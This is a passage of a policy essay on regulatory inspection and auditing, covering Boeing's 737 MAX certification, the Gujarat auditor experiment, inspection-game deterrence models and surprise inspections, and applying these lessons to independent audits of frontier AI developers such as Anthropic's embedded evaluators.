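Delegation was only part of the problem. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Still, an international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that FAA engineers would probably have demanded a closer review of MCAS if they had fully understood it. Delegation did the most damage by cutting the agency off from information, so the officials who could refuse the certificate did not know enough to ask about a problem that Boeing employees knew about.

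In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer picks for its unit, and it assigns its own staff to advise them. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on new safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. A company can be fined if its managers interfere with unit members.

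The last of these rules has proved necessary. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX that the member thought did not meet the standards. The member refused, which is encouraging, but the company still pays both employees.

Delegation remains the normal way to certify large US aircraft in 2026. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. The agency took back final certification of each finished 737 MAX in 2019, then began alternating weeks with Boeing in September 2025. It can now compare how many defects each side finds, much as regulators can when they rotate bank examiners, though Boeing may prepare more carefully for the FAA's weeks.

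### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditors don't work for the company, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, plants required to have yearly pollution audits chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013.

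Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the first group kept hiring their own auditors. In the second group, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Independent teams then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the independent teams.

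Under the old system, the audits were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while back-checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of audit readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear once the regulator received honest figures.

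Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which part of the package was responsible, because random assignment, the central pool, a higher fee than many plants had paid and the back-checks all began together. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, so Duflo and her colleagues could compare the two years, but by then auditors had also learned that the back-checks were real. There are reasons to keep the parts together. An auditor with a guaranteed flat fee has no need to please the plant, but he could invent the readings at his desk if nobody checked them. And if the plant still chose the auditor, it could promise him future work in return for risking that a back-check would expose a false report.

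A second team that measures the smoke from the same chimney should get roughly the same number. But much of an AI audit is a judgement about whether safeguards are adequate, and two honest experts may disagree about that. The Gujarat method would therefore carry over best to test scores, security controls and records of incidents.

### Choosing, paying and striking off auditors

A company that can choose its auditor is more likely to get a false approval, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each have a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a particular unsafe product, and their mistakes are independent. A company that has to accept the first auditor's result has a 20% chance of a pass. If it can consult all three and publish only the best result, its chance is 49%. The regulator or another outside body should therefore assign the auditor, or at least require the company to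 disclose every auditor it approached.

Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists fears AI audits will repeat the history of bond ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a pool. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign raters to many bonds, but the final law first required a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up such a system. Industries used to choosing who checks them don't give up that choice easily, so it is better to decide who chooses AI auditors before AI auditing becomes a large business.

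Restricting what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit matters as much as who pays for the audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very important client for the Houston office that audited it. After Enron's collapse, Congress passed a law in 2002 that barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can revoke their registration. Companies still pay their auditors, so the law left that conflict of interest in place and relied on supervision.

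Supervision of paid auditors has to be strong enough to outweigh the reward for a false report. Suppose a clean report wins an auditor a contract renewal worth $1 million. If someone rechecks a fifth of all reports and detects half of the false ones among them, a false report has a 10% chance of exposure. The auditor would then have to risk losing about $10 million for a false report to be unprofitable on average. Few small firms could pay such a fine, but a firm with many clients could lose that much if it were barred from auditing. The threat is weaker when only a handful of auditors can do the work, because the regulator needs them too.

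### Public or private auditors for AI

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk areas, including aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It divides an audit into three steps: designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where the risks were severe and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, the information was sensitive, and a few firms dominated the market.

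For AI, one recommendation is that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could check governance and security, and test models from the outside. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study shows how existing regimes divide the work, not which division works best. They ranked aviation among the industries with high public involvement. But on the 737 MAX, Boeing employees collected much of the evidence and also judged it, so a government signature can suggest that the government checked more than it did. The study's recommendation still makes sense for AI, because a developer has an interest in the result, and a public tester doesn't need the developer to hire it again.

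However, a government agency may be too slow for AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers who opted in would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Competing certifiers could try different methods, and the proposal includes safeguards to stop them lowering their standards to win business. But they would still face the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat. If they wrongly certified a developer, people harmed by misuse of its models might be unable to sue it.

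Auditors also need to tell the public how much they were able to verify. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose:

| Level | What it would mean | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system | The best current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
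| 2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Auditors take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If this scale is right, even a good AI audit in 2026 could fail to detect that a developer was deliberately misleading the auditors. The audit's level on the scale should therefore appear beside its conclusion, so that nobody mistakes a review of the company's own documents for an investigation.

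The levels measure the depth of an audit, so an auditor with close personal and financial ties to the developer could still have very deep access. To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues separately propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, observe cooling-off periods. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out or support AI assessments and would gain from more demand for them, although the proposals would also subject those organisations to more supervision.

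### State laws

Illinois has chosen annual audits of frontier developers. A fixed schedule stops developers from putting off an audit indefinitely, but it leaves long gaps between audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks, and they propose adding a new review after a major release or a serious incident. An annual audit also creates a valuable contract that comes up for renewal every year. If the developer decides who gets it, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors that Gujarat's plants hired.

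California began with rules for auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading developers and define an adequate audit. This order is reasonable because compulsory audits would do little good if anyone could call themselves an auditor.

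With a registry, the state can strike off an auditor, but someone still has to find the bad audits. A state official can't tell from a finished report whether the auditor ran the tests properly, so the state would need to repeat a random sample of the tests. Standards and a registry also don't remove the conflict of interest when a developer picks and pays a registered evaluator. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on the California legislation, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have admitted they are careful about what they say because they want companies to let them back in.

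Bauer-Kahan believes strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Both may be right, since a law can force a reluctant developer to accept an audit but can't make it volunteer its doubts. Back-checks therefore matter more when audits are compulsory.

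### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider that works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

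The two firms were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that the two would form a joint business group, train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models and sell products together. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reported that Faculty was already working on AI safety with Anthropic and OpenAI when Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy the firm.

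On the day Anthropic appointed Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier developers or accept payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture fails the first condition, and a damaging report about Claude could hurt sales of products that Accenture helps to sell.

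Anthropic said that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice, and that it would fund the work directly because the work was important and urgent. It acknowledged that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. The deal isn't exclusive. Accenture may evaluate other developers, and Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

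Enron provided only a tiny share of Andersen's revenue, but the people auditing it worked in an office that depended on it. The same could happen at Accenture. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty had just over 400 specialists when Accenture announced its purchase, and $200 million a year would be almost $500,000 for each of them.

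Urgency justifies a temporary arrangement, but it doesn't explain why the first evaluator had to be a commercial partner. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by committing to a date for pooled funding and keeping anyone who earns a bonus from Claude sales off the evaluation. Another evaluator should repeat part of Accenture's work without seeing its results.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes much closer to meeting this standard than Accenture does, because it takes no payment for its risk assessments. It can afford to refuse payment because, according to its funding update, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the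 six months to August. Critics such as David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR also accepts model access and free usage from AI companies, which it needs for its research. This creates less dependence than a fee would, but an evaluator can't assess a model without access to it. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

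OpenAI announced four assessors in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI often approves the individual members of their teams. One of the four, Goodfire, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest even if it charges nothing. Disclosure rules should therefore cover takeover talks and job offers as well as fees.

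Gujarat's solution would be harder to apply to AI because there are so few developers and qualified evaluators. If there were only four evaluators, a developer could guess which one was coming and stay on good terms with all of them. A public body could still pay evaluators from a levy on developers, assign two to the same safety claim and have them report separately. But pooled funding wouldn't end developers' control over access, and evaluators won't be free to publish unwelcome findings as long as developers can deny them access the next time.

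## Choosing how often to inspect and whom

Even when a company can't turn inspectors away, they still have to decide which sites to visit and how often. Few agencies can visit every site. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers about 8 million workplaces. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), OSHA and its state partners have the resources to visit less than 1% of them.

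### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company cares only about money and gains G by breaking a rule. The regulator inspects it with probability p, an inspection detects the violation with probability d, and the company then pays a penalty F. On average, breaking the rule costs the company p × d × F, so it complies if

p × d × F > G.

If a company gains $2 million a year by breaking a rule, has a 25% chance of being inspected each year, and an inspection has an 80% chance of finding the violation, its yearly chance of getting caught is 20%. The penalty then has to exceed $10 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. That total can include the gain, so a regulator that makes the company hand back the $2 million also needs a fine of just over $8 million.

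Economists use the same condition for ordinary crime. Durlauf and Nagin stress that it separates the probability of punishment from its severity. In theory, a regulator can replace inspectors with bigger fines, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If the company in the example could pay only $5 million, the regulator would have to inspect it more often than every other year on average.

Real penalties are often far too small to meet this condition. In 2025 OSHA could fine an employer at most $16,550 for a typical serious violation. If the employer has a 1% chance of being inspected each year, the expected fine is about $166 a year, even if the inspector never misses anything. Few safety measures cost so little. Most employers have other reasons to prevent accidents, such as insurance costs, lawsuits and concern for their staff. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of inspections,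 notes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. The condition therefore can't predict how many companies will cheat, but it shows when inspections alone give them no reason to comply.

Doubling the detection rate deters as much as doubling the number of visits. Detection depends on whether the company knows the inspector is coming and on the inspector's schedule. Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020). Inspectors cited roughly 3% fewer violations with each further visit in a day, and about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to run past the end of their usual shift. They also cited more violations if the previous establishment they inspected had done badly.

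An agency can reduce this bias cheaply by sending inspectors to the riskiest sites first and avoiding visits that will run late. The benefits may be smaller than projected. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reported a projection that better schedules could prevent 19 million illnesses. That is hard to believe, because US health officials estimated at the time that contaminated food caused about 48 million illnesses a year, including those from home cooking.

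### When the inspector also chooses

The deterrence condition treats the chance of an inspection as fixed, but an agency can change it. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent like the weather. Police may stop patrolling a road if everyone keeps to the speed limit, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people go out.

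In the inspection game, the company chooses whether to break the rule and the agency chooses whether to inspect. If the agency always inspects, the company complies. The agency then finds no violations and stops inspecting, so the company starts to break the rule again. Neither side can settle on one choice, so both have to randomise.

Suppose a visit costs the agency $40,000, the agency values catching a violation at $500,000, and an inspection detects 80% of violations. A visit is then worth making only if at least 10% of companies break the rule. If a company gains $2 million by breaking the rule and pays a $10 million penalty when caught, companies will break it unless the agency inspects at least 25% of them. The only stable outcome is for 10% of companies to be in violation and 25% to be inspected, because at those rates the agency does equally well whether or not it inspects, and a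 company does equally well whether or not it complies.

| Change | Companies breaking the rule | Companies inspected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| Penalty doubles to $20 million | 10% | 12.5% |
| Cost of a visit halves to $20,000 | 5% | 25% |

A higher penalty makes companies more cautious at first. The agency then finds fewer violations and cuts its visits, until companies are as willing to break the rule as before. Tsebelis applied this argument to regulated industries and concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the agency's incentives, not the company's. He cited a 1978 review that found no firm proof that harsher penalties deter crime. This is weak evidence for his argument, because penalties could still have an effect that the review didn't establish.

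His result also depends on the agency gaining nothing from a higher fine. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In that game, the share of passengers who don't pay equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1 and the fine is €40, 2.5% of passengers travel without a ticket, and doubling the fine halves that share. But an agency funded by fines needs some people to keep breaking the rules. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspected that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise them, but good inspectors can lose money too, since they would collect no fines if everybody paid.

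Real people don't calculate as exactly as the players in these games. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) bases the conclusion in its title on two laboratory experiments. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates people who copy others with better results. Both heavy penalties and penalties barely larger than the gain from crime drove crime out, and crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty didn't matter. I would not set a fine from these simulations, because they run until everyone or no one breaks the law, which doesn't happen in a real industry.

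Tsebelis's argument is still a useful warning that an agency may make fewer visits after a legislature raises a fine. Someone should check that the number of visits has not fallen.

### Publishing a rate and keeping to it

The agency can avoid this outcome by committing to an inspection rate in advance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes this as leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. If the agency in the example publishes a rate of 26% and keeps to it, breaking the rule costs a company $2.08 million on average, more than the $2 million it would gain. Violations fall from 10% to zero, although the agency inspects only one more company in every hundred. The size of the penalty also matters again, because a published rate of 13% would be enough with a $20 million penalty.

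An agency will find it hard to keep its promise to inspect once every company complies, because each visit then costs $40,000 and inspectors find nothing. Cutting visits looks like an easy way to save money, but violations return if the agency does it. The legislature should therefore set a minimum number of visits and fund them separately.

Companies also have to know the inspection rate. Hippel points out that penalties are usually public, while the amount of monitoring is hard to observe. The agency could choose sites by a lottery that outsiders can verify, then publish how many of the chosen sites it visited.

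A legislature that judges inspectors by how many offenders they catch may get less inspection. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* examines an authority that sees only this number. Suppose an agency inspects 60% of companies and 10% break the rule. If its inspections miss nothing, it catches 6% of all companies. If it inspects only 20% and violations rise to 30%, it still catches 6%. The agency now does a third of the work and looks just as good to the legislature, though three times as many companies break the rule.

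Another weakness of a fixed quota is that companies that can count the visits know when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. If she commits to a random schedule, the company obeys the rules while she has visits left, then breaks them whenever it can. With one visit a year, equally likely in any month, a company would have an average of five and a half months in which it could break the rules without risking an inspection.

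The agency can avoid this by holding a new random draw every month, in which each company has a 1 in 12 chance of being inspected regardless of past visits. The average number of visits stays the same, but a company that has just been inspected could be inspected again the next month. About 35% of companies would get no visit in a given year, while others would get two or more and may think that unfair.

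### What an extra visit achieves

Agencies tend to inspect workplaces where people get hurt, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces may suggest that inspections cause accidents. According to AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), statistical adjustments for this can still give very inaccurate results. Choosing which workplaces to inspect at random solves the problem.

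California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some sites in hazardous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar sites that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected sites had 9.4% fewer injuries (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 18%) and 26% lower injury costs (8% to 51%). Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had found no reduction in sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. A study of this size could have missed a small loss, but the result makes it hard to argue that such inspections seriously damage business.

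Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*) studied a federal OSHA programme that randomly chose which dangerous workplaces to inspect. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9%. They then used machine learning to estimate which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries could have prevented nearly as many, and that simpler rule is easier to explain to a company that asks why it was chosen.

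*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a less encouraging experiment by the four economists who had tested auditors in Gujarat. They worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a random group of plants, and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Inspectors cited these plants more than twice as often, but the plants complied only slightly more.

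The regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year, and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

The deterrence condition helps explain the weak result. According to the study's 2014 working paper, the regulator imposed significant costs mainly on extreme polluters. A plant moderately over the limit therefore faced a very small expected penalty, which remained small even when inspections doubled. California's inspectors went to hazardous industries, where they were more likely to find something worth correcting. An agency that can't or won't punish ordinary violations should fix that before it pays for more visits.

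### Random, targeted and fixed visits

Inspectors don't always use their discretion as well as those in India did. In OSHA's early years, its inspectors made over half their visits to small firms, where less than a fifth of serious injuries occurred, according to the Cato Institute's *Politics Polarity Limits OSHA Reform*.

Targeting by formula can also send inspectors to the wrong firms. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform reported that when OSHA relied on injury rates alone, it visited many fully compliant firms and missed others that under-reported injuries or had dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. Johnson and colleagues tested their method on records from before companies had any reason to game it. If a high injury count brings an inspector, a dishonest company can avoid inspection by reporting fewer injuries.

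A fixed schedule, such as examining US banks every 12 or 18 months, leaves nobody out, and outsiders can easily check whether the agency kept to it. But inspectors visit well-run sites as often as bad ones, and companies know roughly when to prepare. A fixed schedule suits industries with few sites and very serious risks, where the agency can visit everyone. In most other industries, an agency needs to mix targeted and random visits.

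Suppose a regulator can make 100 visits a year to 1,000 plants. It rates 100 of them as risky based on its records, and 40 of these are breaking the rules. Another 45 violators are among the other 900. If it visits all the risky plants, it catches 40 violators, assuming inspectors miss nothing, but will never find the other 45. If it moves 20 visits to plants drawn at random from the other 900, it catches 33 violators on average.

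The regulator gives up seven detections to find out whether it is right about which plants are risky. The 20 random visits have a 64% chance of finding at least one violator in a year, and a chance above 99% over five years. The regulator can use what it finds to improve its targeting. Duflo and colleagues found that even the regulator that chose its inspections so well had poor information about how much its plants polluted.

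Random visits at this rate are more useful for informing the regulator than for deterring companies. Each of the 900 plants has only about a 2% chance of a visit each year. If a company gains $2 million from a violation and a visit has an 80% chance of detecting it, the penalty would have to exceed $112 million to deter the company. To catch violators in this group, the regulator will depend heavily on tips from employees, like the one that exposed Able Laboratories. It should make more random visits while its targeting is new or relies on figures the companies supply, and fewer once those visits rarely find anything unexpected.

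### More inspection after a bad result

A past violation is one of the best reasons to inspect a company again. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of responses. A regulator starts with advice and persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the company does not improve, and can finally take away its licence. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates. Settling most cases near the bottom saves money, but persuasion works better if companies believe that the regulator will use the harsher measures.

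The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that inspecting past violators more often can help an agency with weak fines. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $2 million a year, the largest possible fine is $5 million, and inspectors detect 80% of violations. The agency gives ordinary companies a 20% chance of inspection each year. A company that is caught goes onto a watch list, where the chance is 60%, until it has had five clean years. On the list, a violation costs an average of $2.4 million in fines, so the company complies. Off the list, it costs only $800,000, so the company breaks the rule until it is caught again, after about six years on average. It therefore complies about 44% of the time. If the agency spread the same number of visits evenly over time, each violation would cost about $1.5 million, and the company would never comply.

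The watch list works even better if being on it is expensive. If being listed cost the company an extra $2 million a year in staff time, inspection fees and lost business, getting caught would cost $15 million instead of $5 million. A 16% chance of being caught would then be enough to make the company comply all the time.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a system of this kind, the reactor oversight process, since 2000. Every plant gets a baseline of inspections whatever its record, some of them by inspectors stationed at the site. The NRC rates each problem the inspectors find by colour, based where it can on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. It also gives colours to performance figures that the company reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

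| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Baseline inspections; the company fixes the problem |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of how the company diagnosed and fixed the problem |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A deeper inspection, in which the NRC makes its own assessment of how far the problem extends |
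| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A broad inspection of the plant and its management |

Several lesser problems together can also trigger a stronger response, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down if it no longer trusts the company to run it safely. Because the NRC writes down its responses beforehand, outsiders can see whether it acted on its findings, which makes it harder for inspections to become a formality. Plants pay for the extra inspectors by the hour, so a worse colour costs them money even without a fine. But this also gives companies a strong reason to argue that a white finding should be green. The NRC is rewriting many of its rules under the 2025 executive order, so the details may change.

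The system can only respond to problems that someone has noticed. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel liner still held in the pressurised coolant. The plant's performance figures had been green, and the NRC's own inspectors had missed the damage during years of routine visits. The NRC later rated the problem red and did not let the plant restart for two years. More visits of the same kind might not have helped, since inspectors were already at the plant and needed to look in a different place.

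### The British case for fewer inspections

In March 2005 a British government review led by the businessman Philip Hampton argued that regulators inspected too much. They were making around 3 million visits a year, many of them to businesses that posed little risk. Hampton wanted risk assessment to guide every inspection programme and thought regulators could cut inspections by up to a third. His best-known principle was that "no inspection should take place without a reason". The report shaped a statutory code for regulators and later legislation on penalties.

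Much of this was sound. A visit takes up company staff's time as well as the inspector's, and the evidence from OSHA and India suggests that agencies can achieve more with the same number of visits by choosing better which businesses to inspect. Hampton also wanted the time saved to go into advice and into visits to riskier businesses.

But a government short of money can accept the cut and ignore the rest. Steve Tombs and David Whyte, two British criminologists, argued in 2010 that talk of targeting had served as cover for a steep fall in the enforcement of workplace safety law. The California study also weakens the case for large cuts. Its inspectors had no reason to visit one hazardous site rather than another, yet injuries fell, and the researchers detected no harm to business, which fewer visits are supposed to prevent.

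Hampton's report said that risk assessment should always include a small element of random visits, although a strict reading of his principle would rule them out. A regulator that stops all visits to low-risk businesses will soon have no recent evidence that they are low-risk. It should cut routine visits to such a group only while random checks keep finding few serious violations, and restore them when the checks find more.

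## Inspecting without notice

Choosing sites at random achieves less if the regulator then tells each company when the inspector will come. With a day's warning, a company can fill in missing records, put its most careful staff on shift and switch off equipment that breaks the rules. A day is too short to replace a ventilation system or repair years of corrosion. With several months' notice, the company might make such repairs, but then the public would at least benefit from them.

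In the earlier example, a penalty above $10 million would deter a company that had a 25% chance of being inspected each year and an 80% chance of being caught if inspected. If notice cuts that 80% to 20%, the company's yearly chance of getting caught falls from 20% to 5%, and the penalty has to exceed $40 million to deter it. To keep the $10 million penalty, the regulator would have to inspect every company every year, which would take four times as many visits.

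### Restaurants, air monitors and hospitals

Many casinos and shopping malls in Las Vegas contain several restaurants, and a health inspector often checks more than one on the same trip. The first gets no warning, but the others can hear that an inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compares each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later, across 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21% more demerits and cited it for 31% more critical violations, which bear directly on food poisoning. The later restaurants had an average of 84 minutes to prepare.

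They seem to have spent the time on whatever they could fix quickly. Inspectors found 26% more lapses in procedure, such as unwashed hands, at restaurants they visited first, but only about 5% more faults in things like plumbing and refrigeration. Fatigue is not a good explanation, because tired inspectors would presumably overlook a broken refrigerator as well as dirty hands. The result also held when Makofske left out inspections late in a shift. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), an earlier study of Los Angeles, found that surprise inspections detected 16% more of the most serious violations.

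These effects are much smaller than the fall from 80% to 20% in the example. If a surprise visit detects 80% of violations, 31% more than a visit with 84 minutes' warning, the visit with warning detects about 61%. The penalty then has to rise from $10 million to about $13 million, rather than to $40 million as in the example. But a company with weeks to prepare, or one willing to falsify its records, could hide much more than a kitchen can in an hour and a half.

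To save money, the EPA lets many US sites measure fine particles only one day in six, on a calendar it publishes a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on those days with the other five. Particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap around one-in-six-day sites disappeared when their monitors were retired.

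The 1.6% gap is small, but it rose to over 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and fell to almost zero when the same county's air had been good. Factories were probably not the only cause. The EPA penalises whole areas for dirty air, so local governments also want low readings. On days when the monitors were running, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less.

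Random dates might not solve this, because the local agencies that help run the monitors would have to know them. The agencies may also be able to turn a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that appeared to have been shut down strategically. Daily measurement would at least make it useless to know the schedule. By Zou's figures, it would add about $12 million a year, for some 600 sites, to the $48 million that the whole network costs.

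In Danish hospitals, by contrast, notice made little difference. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 23 public hospitals to surprise or announced visits. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the surveyors and assumed the survey would take place just before it. At 12 of the hospitals, the surveyors came about three months early. Across all 23, they took 16,202 measurements on 113 indicators of quality and safety. The hospitals met the standard in 96.0% of measurements on surprise visits and 96.5% on announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points worse under surprise to 1.3 points better.

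### Why notice mattered less in Denmark

The Danish hospitals had little reason to prepare, because Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect accreditation. A Las Vegas restaurant, by contrast, has to post its grade at the entrance, and the health district closes it if it gets more than 40 demerits. Zou's results also suggest that consequences matter, because the same counties behaved differently depending on how close they were to a penalty.

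The Danish result is also less conclusive than it looks. The hospitals failed so few indicators that even a large relative change would be very few percentage points. If surprise inspections raised the failure rate by 31%, the same proportion as for critical violations in Las Vegas, it would go from 3.5% to 4.6%, a difference well within the confidence interval. The trial does show that the five-point difference Ehlers and colleagues had expected is very unlikely.

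Together, the studies suggest that advance notice does the most harm when a company stands to lose something and can hide or fix the problem before the inspector arrives. A regulator that wants to help cooperative hospitals improve can probably announce its visits. The Danish trial is not good evidence for announcing inspections that can close a factory.

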